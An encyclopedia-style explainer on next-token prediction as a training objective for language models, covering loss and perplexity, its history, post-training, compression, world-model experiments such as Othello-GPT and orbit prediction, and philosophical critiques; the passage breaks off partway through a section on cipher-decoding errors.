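# Next-token prediction and other training objectives for large models

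## How next-token prediction works

Next-token prediction is the first stage of training for the large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A neural network processes an enormous quantity of existing text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the network to give a somewhat higher probability to the token that actually came next. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further by other methods, such as rewarding correct answers.

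Some researchers see next-token prediction as a general foundation for almost any ability, while others see it as a crude substitute for understanding, with built-in faults that a different objective would avoid. Their disagreement often depends on details of the procedure, and people regularly credit or blame the objective for things that come from the network's design, its data or the way it produces text.

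### Tokens, parameters and probabilities

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes in a stretch of text, called the context, and returns a probability for each word that could follow. In the book's running example, a model given the context "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

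Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

The model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent the tokens, multiplies and adds through many layers, and outputs a score for each token in the vocabulary. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, which store what the model learns in training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens of text.

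The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In a toy vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become the probabilities in the example above, 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

### The loss

A training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, and so the thing on which the procedure grades the model. The one used here rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-token probabilities:

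P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The rule is exact and doesn't depend on any assumption about language, so a model that gives next-token probabilities at every point also assigns a probability to every possible text. In principle, working one token at a time loses nothing. The order doesn't have to be left to right, since the same kind of product works for any fixed order of the tokens.

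To grade the predictions, training uses the cross-entropy loss. In general, cross-entropy compares a correct distribution y with a predicted distribution ŷ by summing −y(w) × log ŷ(w) over every token w in the vocabulary. Real text contains just one next token at each position, so y is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, and every term of the sum vanishes except one. What remains is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The loss for a text of T tokens is the average of that cost:

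loss = −(1/T) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)]

Suppose a text begins "The dog chased" and goes on "the cat upstairs". With logarithms to base 2, the costs come out in bits:

| True next token | Probability from the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| cat | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| upstairs | 0.125 | 3 bits |

The mean loss is 2 bits per token. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the mean loss in bits, here 2² = 4. The chain rule gives the same perplexity. The three tokens together have a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit of the loss from bits to nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats) but does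 not change the perplexity.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, because it is an average per token. This makes it hard to use perplexity to compare two models with very different tokenizers.

Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling the probability of the true token always lowers it by one bit, whether the probability goes from 0.5 to 1 or from 0.001 to 0.002. If the model gave the true token a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite. If "all" follows some context in 44 cases out of 100, the model gets the lowest average loss over the 100 cases by giving "all" a probability of exactly 0.44. Even then the loss is above zero, because the text is uncertain at that point, and this uncertainty sets a minimum that no model can go below on average.

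### How training changes the model

Training starts with random parameter values and improves them by gradient descent. For each parameter, the procedure calculates a slope, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. The procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with the next batch of text.

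In the four-word example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44. If "all" is the true next word, the correction at the network's output raises its score in proportion to 0.56, the probability it lacked, and lowers the scores for "the", "your" and "that" in proportion to their probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The correction is very small when the true word already had a probability close to 1. Backpropagation carries the correction back through the layers, so one wrong prediction can change parameters throughout the network.

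Many other kinds of machine learning need people to label the examples first (this photograph shows a cat, this review is negative). Next-token prediction doesn't, because the next token in the text is already the right answer. This is usually called self-supervised learning. In a chunk of five tokens, for example, the first four go into the model and the second to the fifth serve as the answers, so the chunk yields four graded predictions. Much of the method's appeal is that it can use almost any text as training material.

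Next-token prediction is also computationally efficient to train on a transformer, the network design behind most current large language models. A transformer processes all the positions in a text in parallel. Each position draws on other positions through a mechanism called attention, and a "causal mask" blocks attention to later positions. The prediction made at the third token therefore depends only on the first three tokens, even though the fourth is in the same input. One pass over the text produces a prediction at every position, and training can score all of them together.

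### Training on real text, generating from the model's own

Training can grade all positions at once only because the whole text exists beforehand. Each prediction is based on the true preceding text, regardless of what the model predicted earlier. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the text is "so long and thanks for all", and after "so long and" the model puts nearly all its probability on "goodbye". Training penalizes the model for giving "thanks" a low probability, but the next prediction still starts from "so long and thanks".

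A model in use generates text autoregressively, with no true text to follow. It computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling routine picks one, and that token is added to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context, and the process repeats until it produces a special token that marks the end. If the routine picks "goodbye", that token stays in the context and every later prediction is conditioned on it. Generation is slower per token than training because each step has to wait for the tokens from earlier steps.

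A model answers a user's question with the same loop. Given "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model puts a high probability on "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in the context, on "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin explain that the training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

Teacher forcing is a way of training a model, while autoregressive generation is a way of producing text. They are easy to confuse because both go left to right and involve the same probabilities, but an argument against one need not apply to the other. Some critics say that errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output. Others say that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to plan, which is a claim about training and would hold even if generation went perfectly.

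### Where the method came from

In 1951, before today's neural networks existed, the mathematician Claude Shannon used next-letter prediction to try to measure how much information a letter of English carries. In the experiments he described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter, and gave the right letter after every miss. In one passage of 129 letters, the guesser got 89 right (69%). Most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a second version, the guesser kept trying until the letter was right, and needed only one try for 79 of 102 letters.

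Shannon used counts of this kind to work out limits on the entropy of English, meaning the average number of bits per letter that remain uncertain to an ideal predictor. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, the figure would be about 4.76 bits. Statistics on groups of three letters lowered it to about 3.1. When the guesser could see the previous 100 letters, Shannon put it between 0.6 and 1.3. The samples were small and he acknowledged considerable sampling error, so the range is better evidence that long context helps a great deal than of any exact value. He also had people guess the letter before a known passage. They found this much harder, but their correct first guesses fell only from 70 out of 101 letters to 66 out of 101.

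Shannon used prediction for measurement and did not train a model. But he saw that a good predictor can also compress text, which matters for the later history. An exact twin of the guesser could rebuild the whole passage from the record of misses alone, because the twin would make all the same correct guesses.

For decades afterwards, working language models were n-gram models, which are tables of how often each word follows the previous one or two (occasionally up to four). These tables are limited because most longer word sequences never occur in the training text. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) calculate that a full table for ten consecutive words, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would need about 10⁵⁰ entries. They instead trained a neural network to learn a list of 30 to 100 numbers for each word and a function that turned the lists for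 the last few words into probabilities for the next. Words with similar uses end up with similar lists, so a network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also gives some probability to "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence never appeared in the training text.

The network learned by taking a gradient step after each word of text, much as described above. On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words of varied English, the best n-gram model reached a perplexity of 312 on unseen text, and the best neural system reached 252. That system averaged the network's probabilities with those of a three-word n-gram model; the best network on its own reached 268. On a larger body of Associated Press news, the gap narrowed to 109 for the neural system against 117 for the best n-gram model, and training took about three weeks on 40 processors. The network also benefited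 from four words of context, while the n-gram models gained almost nothing beyond two. Bengio and colleagues cite forerunners in neural language modelling from the 1990s, to which they added scale and a direct comparison with the best statistical models of the time.

### Objective, architecture, data and sampling

Bengio and colleagues maximised the average log probability of the true next word, minus a small penalty on large parameters. That average is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so the core of the objective has stayed the same for more than twenty years, while almost everything around it has changed. It helps to treat the parts separately, since each can change without the others.

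The architecture is the design of the network. Bengio's network took a fixed window of a few words as input. Later models used LSTMs, which carry a running memory from token to token, and then transformers. State space models are a newer alternative. Developers can train any of these on the same text with the same loss, so Jurafsky and Martin describe the training algorithm while treating the network as a black box. If a transformer fails at something and an LSTM trained with the same objective does not, the objective is not the cause.

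The training data can also change while the network design and the loss stay the same. In continued pretraining, for example, a developer who wants a model for legal or medical text takes a finished general model and keeps training it on documents from that field. The resulting model will behave differently, sometimes very differently, but it is still a next-token predictor in the same sense.

Sampling means choosing a token using the probabilities the model has computed, and it involves no training. Always taking the most probable token gives generic and often repetitive text. Drawing strictly according to the probabilities regularly produces odd tokens, because the unlikely ones are individually rare but add up. A common compromise is to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax step. In the running example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59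 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. A model that seems dull or erratic may just have a poor temperature setting.

It is hard to change only the training objective. Multi-token prediction comes close. It adds some output layers but otherwise keeps the same network and text, and its loss is the sum of the losses for predicting several tokens ahead instead of one. Most other alternatives also change the architecture or the way the model generates output, so comparisons between objectives are often hard to interpret.

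### The stages of a present-day model

Pretraining is next-token prediction on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is not always what a user wants. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model from OpenAI responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. All later training is called post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy on the next token, but it counts only the response tokens, so this stage mainly changes the data. Preference alignment changes the objective, using pairs of responses in which a person or another model has judged one to be better. Training makes the better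 response more probable and the worse one less probable. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems with checkable answers, typically in mathematics, and training reinforces the attempts that an automatic check finds correct. Companies with closed models do not publish their full training methods, so this is an outline of common practice, and individual models may well differ.

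### The rival objectives

*The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, covers most of the other objectives that apply to text. In masked-token prediction, the model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. In a variant called replaced-token detection, it identifies which tokens in a passage were substituted by another network. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the next several tokens at once. A diffusion language model learns to restore text at every degree of damage, up to a sequence in which every token is hidden, so it can write from scratch by repeated repair. In latent prediction, the model predicts an internal representation of the missing data instead of the data itself. This representation is a list of numbers that ideally keeps the meaning and drops the incidental detail. Reinforcement learning has no target text. The model writes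 something and receives a score, and training makes that output more or less likely accordingly. Developers mostly apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, though some researchers have begun to use reward during pretraining too.

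## What a model must learn to predict text well

Many researchers expect next-token prediction to produce knowledge of grammar, facts, arithmetic and people, on the grounds that a model can't predict text really well without it. The argument has three premises:

- A model can lower its loss on new text only by capturing regularities.
- The regularities in text come from whatever produced the text, including facts about the world, reasoning, and the knowledge and aims of the authors.
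- At a low enough loss the cheap regularities have run out, and further improvement requires modelling those causes.

Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 =". A model that has learned only how often each token occurs will spread its probability over thousands of tokens. A model that has learned that numbers follow an equals sign will do much better, and one that also knows that an even number times any whole number is even will do slightly better again. To put most of its probability on 408, a model must either have memorized this product or be able to multiply. There are far too many products to memorize, so it has to learn to multiply. The same reasoning applies to a witness statement or a love letter, except that some of what determines the text is then a person's thoughts and feelings.

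In the best-known version of the argument, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, describes text as a shadow of the processes that caused it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. One of his examples is a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. To assign a high probability to the right name, a model must keep track of the plot and use the clues.

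All this applies to a model with a very low loss. Training may never reach a loss that low, or may reach it in a way nobody thought of. The experiments are mostly about these two possibilities.

### The link with compression

The premise that a model must learn regularities in text to lower its loss has an exact counterpart in data compression. Shannon noticed that someone who makes the same guesses as a good guesser could rebuild a text from the guesser's misses alone. Arithmetic coding turns this idea into a procedure that works with any language model. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigns it. It then keeps the true token's share, divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text.

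With the model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to "the", "cat" and "upstairs", the interval remaining after three divisions is 1/64 wide. Identifying an interval that narrow takes about 6 binary digits, and those digits are the compressed file. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the tokens.

The losses on the three tokens also add up to 6 bits, because the expected length of the compressed file equals the cross-entropy loss (*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, 2024). A model with a lower loss on some text can therefore store that text in fewer bits. Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) and found that language models work as general-purpose compressors, even for images and recorded speech.

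No method can compress random data, so a model saves bits only by capturing regularities in the text. It can't store all of its training text, because the text is much larger than the model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 0.8 terabytes, while its 15 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, take up about 60 terabytes. A model can memorize some passages, but most of the saving has to come from patterns that many texts share.

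Some researchers go further and treat compression as a measure of intelligence. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* reports that benchmark scores rise almost linearly as models compress text better. This is a correlation among models trained in broadly similar ways, so it is weaker than the mathematical equivalence between prediction and compression, and it doesn't establish that better compression causes the higher scores.

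There is also a problem of emphasis. The file shrinks by one bit whether the model has learned a turn of phrase or the correct dose of a drug. Ordinary words vastly outnumber the tokens that settle a factual question, so a model can reduce its loss a good deal while learning little that anyone cares about, and can learn something important with hardly any effect on the loss. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun's case for predicting representations starts partly from this waste of effort on detail.)

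### Inferring a hidden source

Even a very simple predictor can track something that is not stated in the text. Suppose two authors, A and B, have written equally many texts using only the tokens "x" and "y". A writes "x" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the texts do not identify their author.

A would produce "x x" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Since the authors were equally likely to begin with, the chance that A is writing is, by Bayes' rule, 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. The probability that the next token is "x" is then 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.89.

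| Text so far | Chance that A is writing | Probability that "x" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| x x | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| x x y | 0.9 | 0.82 |

A model that ignored the authors would give "x" a probability of 0.5 every time, for a loss of 1 bit on every token. A model that infers the author also has a loss of 1 bit on the first token, but its average loss falls to 0.68 bits on the second and 0.59 on the third, and continues towards 0.47 bits, the average loss for a reader who knew the author. The loss contains no term for authorship, so training favours the inference only because it improves the predictions.

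Each "x" multiplies the odds on A by 9 and each "y" divides them by 9, so the model only needs to keep a running count of the "x"s minus the "y"s. Whether such a count amounts to a model of the author depends partly on how one defines "model".

Theoretical work suggests that trained networks hold summaries of this kind. According to *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, the internal representations of autoregressive models correspond to "predictive sufficient statistics", which are summaries of the past that keep everything relevant to the future. When there is a hidden source, the summary can be a probability distribution over the possible sources, and the paper's experiments extracted such information from transformers. *I Predict Therefore I Am* proves that, under fairly mild conditions, next-token training leads to representations that approximate the logarithms of the probabilities of hidden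 concepts. In the two-author case, the logarithm of the odds is the running count times a constant, which a network can easily add up.

With two possible sources, the current belief is a single number between 0 and 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and each new token moves the point. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from sources whose hidden state also changes from step to step. For one of these sources, the points representing an ideal observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear map from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) reproduced this fractal. The activations also held information about tokens beyond the next one. Similarly, some language models represent a rhyming word before writing the line that leads to it. Researchers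 call the arrangement of beliefs in the activations belief-state geometry. It is good evidence that prediction can teach a network to track hidden states, at least when there are few of them and an ideal predictor is simple enough to calculate.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, turns the premise about modelling causes into a theorem. Suppose that the world can be in any of several states, and that each state gives its own probabilities for the next token in every context. A model's internal code for these states may keep two of them apart or merge them. The lowest loss that any model can reach with a given code is then

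lowest loss = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of merging

Unavoidable uncertainty is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true state. Merging states adds a loss equal to a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities differ between the merged states, averaged over the contexts in the training text. In the two-author example, a model that merges A and B has to predict 50/50, so its loss is 1 bit. Of this, 0.47 bits is unavoidable and 0.53 bits comes from merging.

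Merging states adds no loss only if they give the same next-token probabilities in essentially every training context. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore distinguishes all states that don't meet this condition, and the simplest such model distinguishes only those. Dalla Riva tested the formula on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto* in several languages, with the language as the hidden state, and the measured excess loss matched the formula.

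The theorem supports the general argument but also limits it. If authors A and B together accounted for only one token in a million, merging them would raise the average loss by about half a millionth of a bit, so any pressure towards a simpler model could easily remove the distinction. And if two states never make a difference in the training text, a perfectly trained model may merge them and then fail when a user asks about a situation where they differ. Dalla Riva also points out that the theorem describes the target of training and does not prove that gradient descent reaches it.

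### Is it harder to predict text than to write it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, argues against the common intuition that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. His reason is that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it.

Text can be harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". Its author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model gets the product first, so it has to factor 8633 before it can be confident about the rest. For primes with hundreds of digits, no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Similarly, scientists run an experiment before they report the result, while a model has to predict the result without running the experiment. A person may spend hours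 on a paragraph that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even typos, which writers make without effort, are hard to predict, because a model would need to know which ones a particular writer tends to make.

Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being human, and that a system trained to do it need not think the way people do. The first claim is right in the sense that human-level prediction does not minimize the loss. A model could keep improving long after it had surpassed every author in its training data.

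Critics mostly accept this argument but deny that we can learn much about actual models from it. In a hypothetical version of rock-paper-scissors, each player sees the opponent's move beforehand, but encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, which may be beyond any mathematician. A program trained on this game would probably learn to play at random and win a third of the rounds. The difficulty of a perfect score is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce. Likewise, a model that sees the product of two enormous primes and must predict the factors can output plausible-looking digits, incur a higher loss there, and improve elsewhere. This objection accepts the first two premises but questions the practical use of the third, because no one knows how close to the limit training will come.

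People write out their reasoning, so a model can reach a correct conclusion by predicting, one step at a time, what a competent person would write. An ability learned by copying human methods in this way may not extend to problems that people can't solve, at least until some other kind of training improves it.

*Why think step by step?* (2023) provides some evidence that written steps matter. It tested language models on estimating one variable from the value of another. When the training data had often shown the two together, the direct estimates were almost exactly right. When it had not, the estimates drifted towards the overall frequency of the target, as if the model had not been given the other variable's value. Intermediate steps can help in such cases, but only if the model has learned reliable estimates for each step. So a model's direct predictions can miss a fact that the training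 text as a whole implies.

Chess is a useful test of whether learning to predict human text limits a model to human ability. A model trained on the moves of human games learns to expect human moves, including blunders, while a program trained to win isn't trained to imitate them. But the order of information in the text changes what the prediction objective rewards. If each record names the winner before the moves, the objective rewards predicting moves that fit that result. A user can then ask for a game that White wins, and a good enough predictor might play White better than most of the people it learned from.

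### Reading a board from a list of moves

To test whether prediction leads a model to represent the causes of its data, researchers need to know exactly what those causes are. This is why so many experiments use games and simulations.

In the best-known experiment, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The transcripts listed only which square each player chose. The model, Othello-GPT, received no rules and no picture of the board, yet it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations, and it succeeded for most squares. When they edited the activations to correspond to a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board. This indicates that Othello-GPT was using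 the information about the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues later found that probes work better when they label tiles relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white.

Othello-GPT became a standard example for the view that prediction produces world models, meaning internal representations of the state and dynamics of whatever generated the data. Probes may find many different things in a network's activations, but they can't show which of them the network uses when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a behavioural test called an inductive bias probe. The researcher gives every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on a few labelled games, and looks at how it labels other games. If the model represents games by their boards, two games that lead to the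 same board should get the same label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Each of these two properties gets a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. On the new test, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer fine-tuned from random parameters, without pretraining, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, pretraining did not make the transformer rely more on the board when learning a new task.

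All the networks tended to make the same kind of error, grouping together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense for a network scored on its next token. The differences between such boards will matter later in the game, but a transformer can look back at all the earlier moves at every step, so it can work out the rest of the board when it needs to.

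These results are broadly consistent with Othello-GPT's. A network can represent enough of the board to choose legal moves, and change its moves when someone edits that representation, without organizing everything it later learns around the board. But these results are evidence against the stronger claim that good prediction produces a clean, reusable model of the game. Vafa and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of an Othello model's internals, which found a "bag of heuristics" (many partial rules) rather than one coherent procedure.

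The architecture may matter as well as the objective. In a simpler task, the networks tracked a walker moving back and forth along a line of five positions. With the same data and next-token loss, an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer would resemble Johannes Kepler or Isaac Newton in how it handled planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Newton later explained them with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies grows with both masses and falls with the square of the distance. This law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

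They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions of the planets and sun into sequences of tokens, 20 billion in all. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, with 1 as a perfect score.)

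The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model estimated the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 other solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different laws, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses and did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

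The objection is that a model can reach low loss through shortcuts, without modelling the causes. The transformer's loss was very low, and the causes were simple and known. But the orbits in this simulation were rather easy to predict with shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on each other, so each orbit was close to a plain ellipse, and a model that can continue an ellipse has little to gain from a theory of gravity. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data held very little information about that mass, which is part of the force law. By Dalla Riva's theorem, a model can ignore distinctions that do not help it predict the data. Still, these features of the data do not explain why the transformer's law of gravity left out distance.

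Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, responded to Vafa and colleagues by trying to repair the model, and attributed much of its failure to the tokens. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so two neighbouring positions are at first as unrelated as two distant ones. The model has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its token representations had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. Without an accurate map of positions, a model can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them. In smaller experiments, more data and fewer bins each improved the map.

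Liu and colleagues then dropped the tokens and trained transformers to predict the coordinates directly as numbers, using squared error as the loss. This had worked worse for Vafa and colleagues, because small errors build up when the model takes its own predictions as input, and nothing corrects them. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions in the context during training, so the model learned to handle imperfect input. With the noise tuned, predicting coordinates directly worked better than predicting tokens at every amount of data they tried.

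Even so, the repaired model did not learn Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). In effect, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve. When the researchers cut the context to two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

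Over a short, fixed time step, a planet's next position is roughly its current position, plus its last movement, plus a correction proportional to the force. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse, so a network limited to two points has to calculate the correction. The result is therefore less of a discovery by the network than it first appears, because the restriction ruled out the main alternative, fitting an ellipse. All of Liu and colleagues' orbits also had the same gravitational constant and central mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with probes and did not apply Vafa and colleagues' test of how the model learns new tasks.

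Models with longer contexts made better predictions, which is the most awkward finding for the general argument. They fitted an ellipse to many points, which averages out noise that stepping forward from two points does not. In this setting the Keplerian models had the lower loss, and the researchers got Newtonian ones by removing context that would have improved the predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. They suspect that only a model of the mechanism would work in situations far outside the training data, though their experiments didn't test this.

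### Form and meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more basic objection in 2020. They distinguish the form of language, which is the marks or sounds, from its meaning, which links the form to something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve. They argue that a model that sees only form has nothing from which to learn that link. They accept that text depends on the world and on people's intentions, but they dispute that a good enough predictor must therefore have modelled them.

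In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts replying as one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a stick or a bear and can't connect the words to anything.

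Chat models can now give sensible advice about bears, which weakens the example as a prediction about usefulness. However, these models learned from far more text, and more varied text, than two islanders could exchange, and developers also trained them in other ways. Their success does not settle the philosophical point, since Bender and Koller could say that the advice has meaning only for the person who reads it.

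*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that an ideal predictor's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which others, meaning that the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. In the paper's mathematical model, speakers write sentences based on their beliefs about the world. The language model is trained only on the sentences, so at best it learns an average over all the worlds the speakers might have had in mind. The proof assumes that speakers are cooperative and avoid stating what they have already implied, because that habit affects how often one sentence follows another. Under this assumption, at least one part of meaning can be learned from text alone. But entailment is only a relation between sentences, so knowing that "it is a poodle" entails "it is a dog" is not enough to know what a dog is.

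### What the text leaves out

People write because of facts, goals and circumstances that often don't appear on the page. A model trained on text alone can only learn what usually follows a given passage, averaged over all the circumstances in which someone might have written it. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) uses statistics to show that this average can be misleading even when the model predicts perfectly.

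In Corielli's example, a sequence of 0s and 1s comes from one of two hidden regimes: one in which the digits strictly alternate, and one in which each digit is a fair coin toss. He lets the regime change over time, but the effect is easier to see if it stays fixed and the two are equally likely at the start. If the text so far is "0 1 0 1", the alternating regime was certain to produce those three changes, while the coin had a one in eight chance. The probability of the alternating regime is therefore 8/9, and an ideal predictor assigns a probability of 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2), or about 94%, to the next digit being 0.

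If the coin is in fact generating the digits, the true probability is 50%. The predictor is much too confident, even though it has unlimited capacity, made no errors in training and used the text as well as possible. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap, because the text was not sufficient to reveal the regime. The true uncertainty is 1 bit, while the predictor's is about 0.31 bits. Raising the sampling temperature does not help, since it only flattens the probabilities and adds errors when the digits do alternate.

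Under this objection, a model must still learn regularities to reach low loss, but the causes of a text can't always be recovered from the text itself. How serious this is depends on whom the model is compared with. When an ideal predictor sees "0 1 0 1", another 0 follows 94% of the time, so its confidence is right on average, and a person who had only the text could do no better. Someone who wrote the text or was in the room could often predict more accurately, and a user who asks a model about their own illness or contract is usually in a situation that no training text describes.

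Averages from a collection of documents are a good guide to new cases only if the processes that produced the documents are stable enough, an assumption that statisticians call ergodicity. The documents must also contain enough evidence to separate the sources mixed together in them, which is the problem of mixture identifiability. Corielli argues that archives of human writing only partly meet the first condition, because they come from many periods and institutions with different habits.

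The remedy is information from outside the text so far, such as a retrieved document, the output of a program or a correction from a person. Corielli treats all of these as a signal that indicates the true regime with some reliability. The signal makes the true regime the more probable one only if its reliability exceeds the probability that the model already gives to the wrong regime, which here is 8/9, or about 89%. If a signal that is 80% reliable points to the coin, the model still gives the alternating regime a probability of 67%. At 90% reliability that probability drops to 47%, and it falls to zero only if the signal is never wrong. The calculation also assumes that the model has learned to treat the signal as evidence, which training on text may not have taught it.

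## Errors and habits that come from predicting text

A model learns to predict text, but people use it to decode messages, look up facts and solve puzzles. The best prediction isn't always the best answer, and the differences between them show which mistakes to expect. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared this to human back pain, which biologists partly blame on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They argued that a language model can have similar leftovers from its training task, training text or architecture.

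### Common answers and common tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the decoded sentence is likely in ordinary English.

For a text predictor it can matter. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given the input is proportional to

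P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, it would give every wrong decoding zero probability, however common that sentence was in English. An imperfect model gives some probability to decodings that are nearly right. Suppose that, from the cipher alone, the model would favour the right sentence over a nearly right one by 10 to 1, but the nearly right one is 100 times as common in English. The model then prefers the wrong sentence by 10 to 1.

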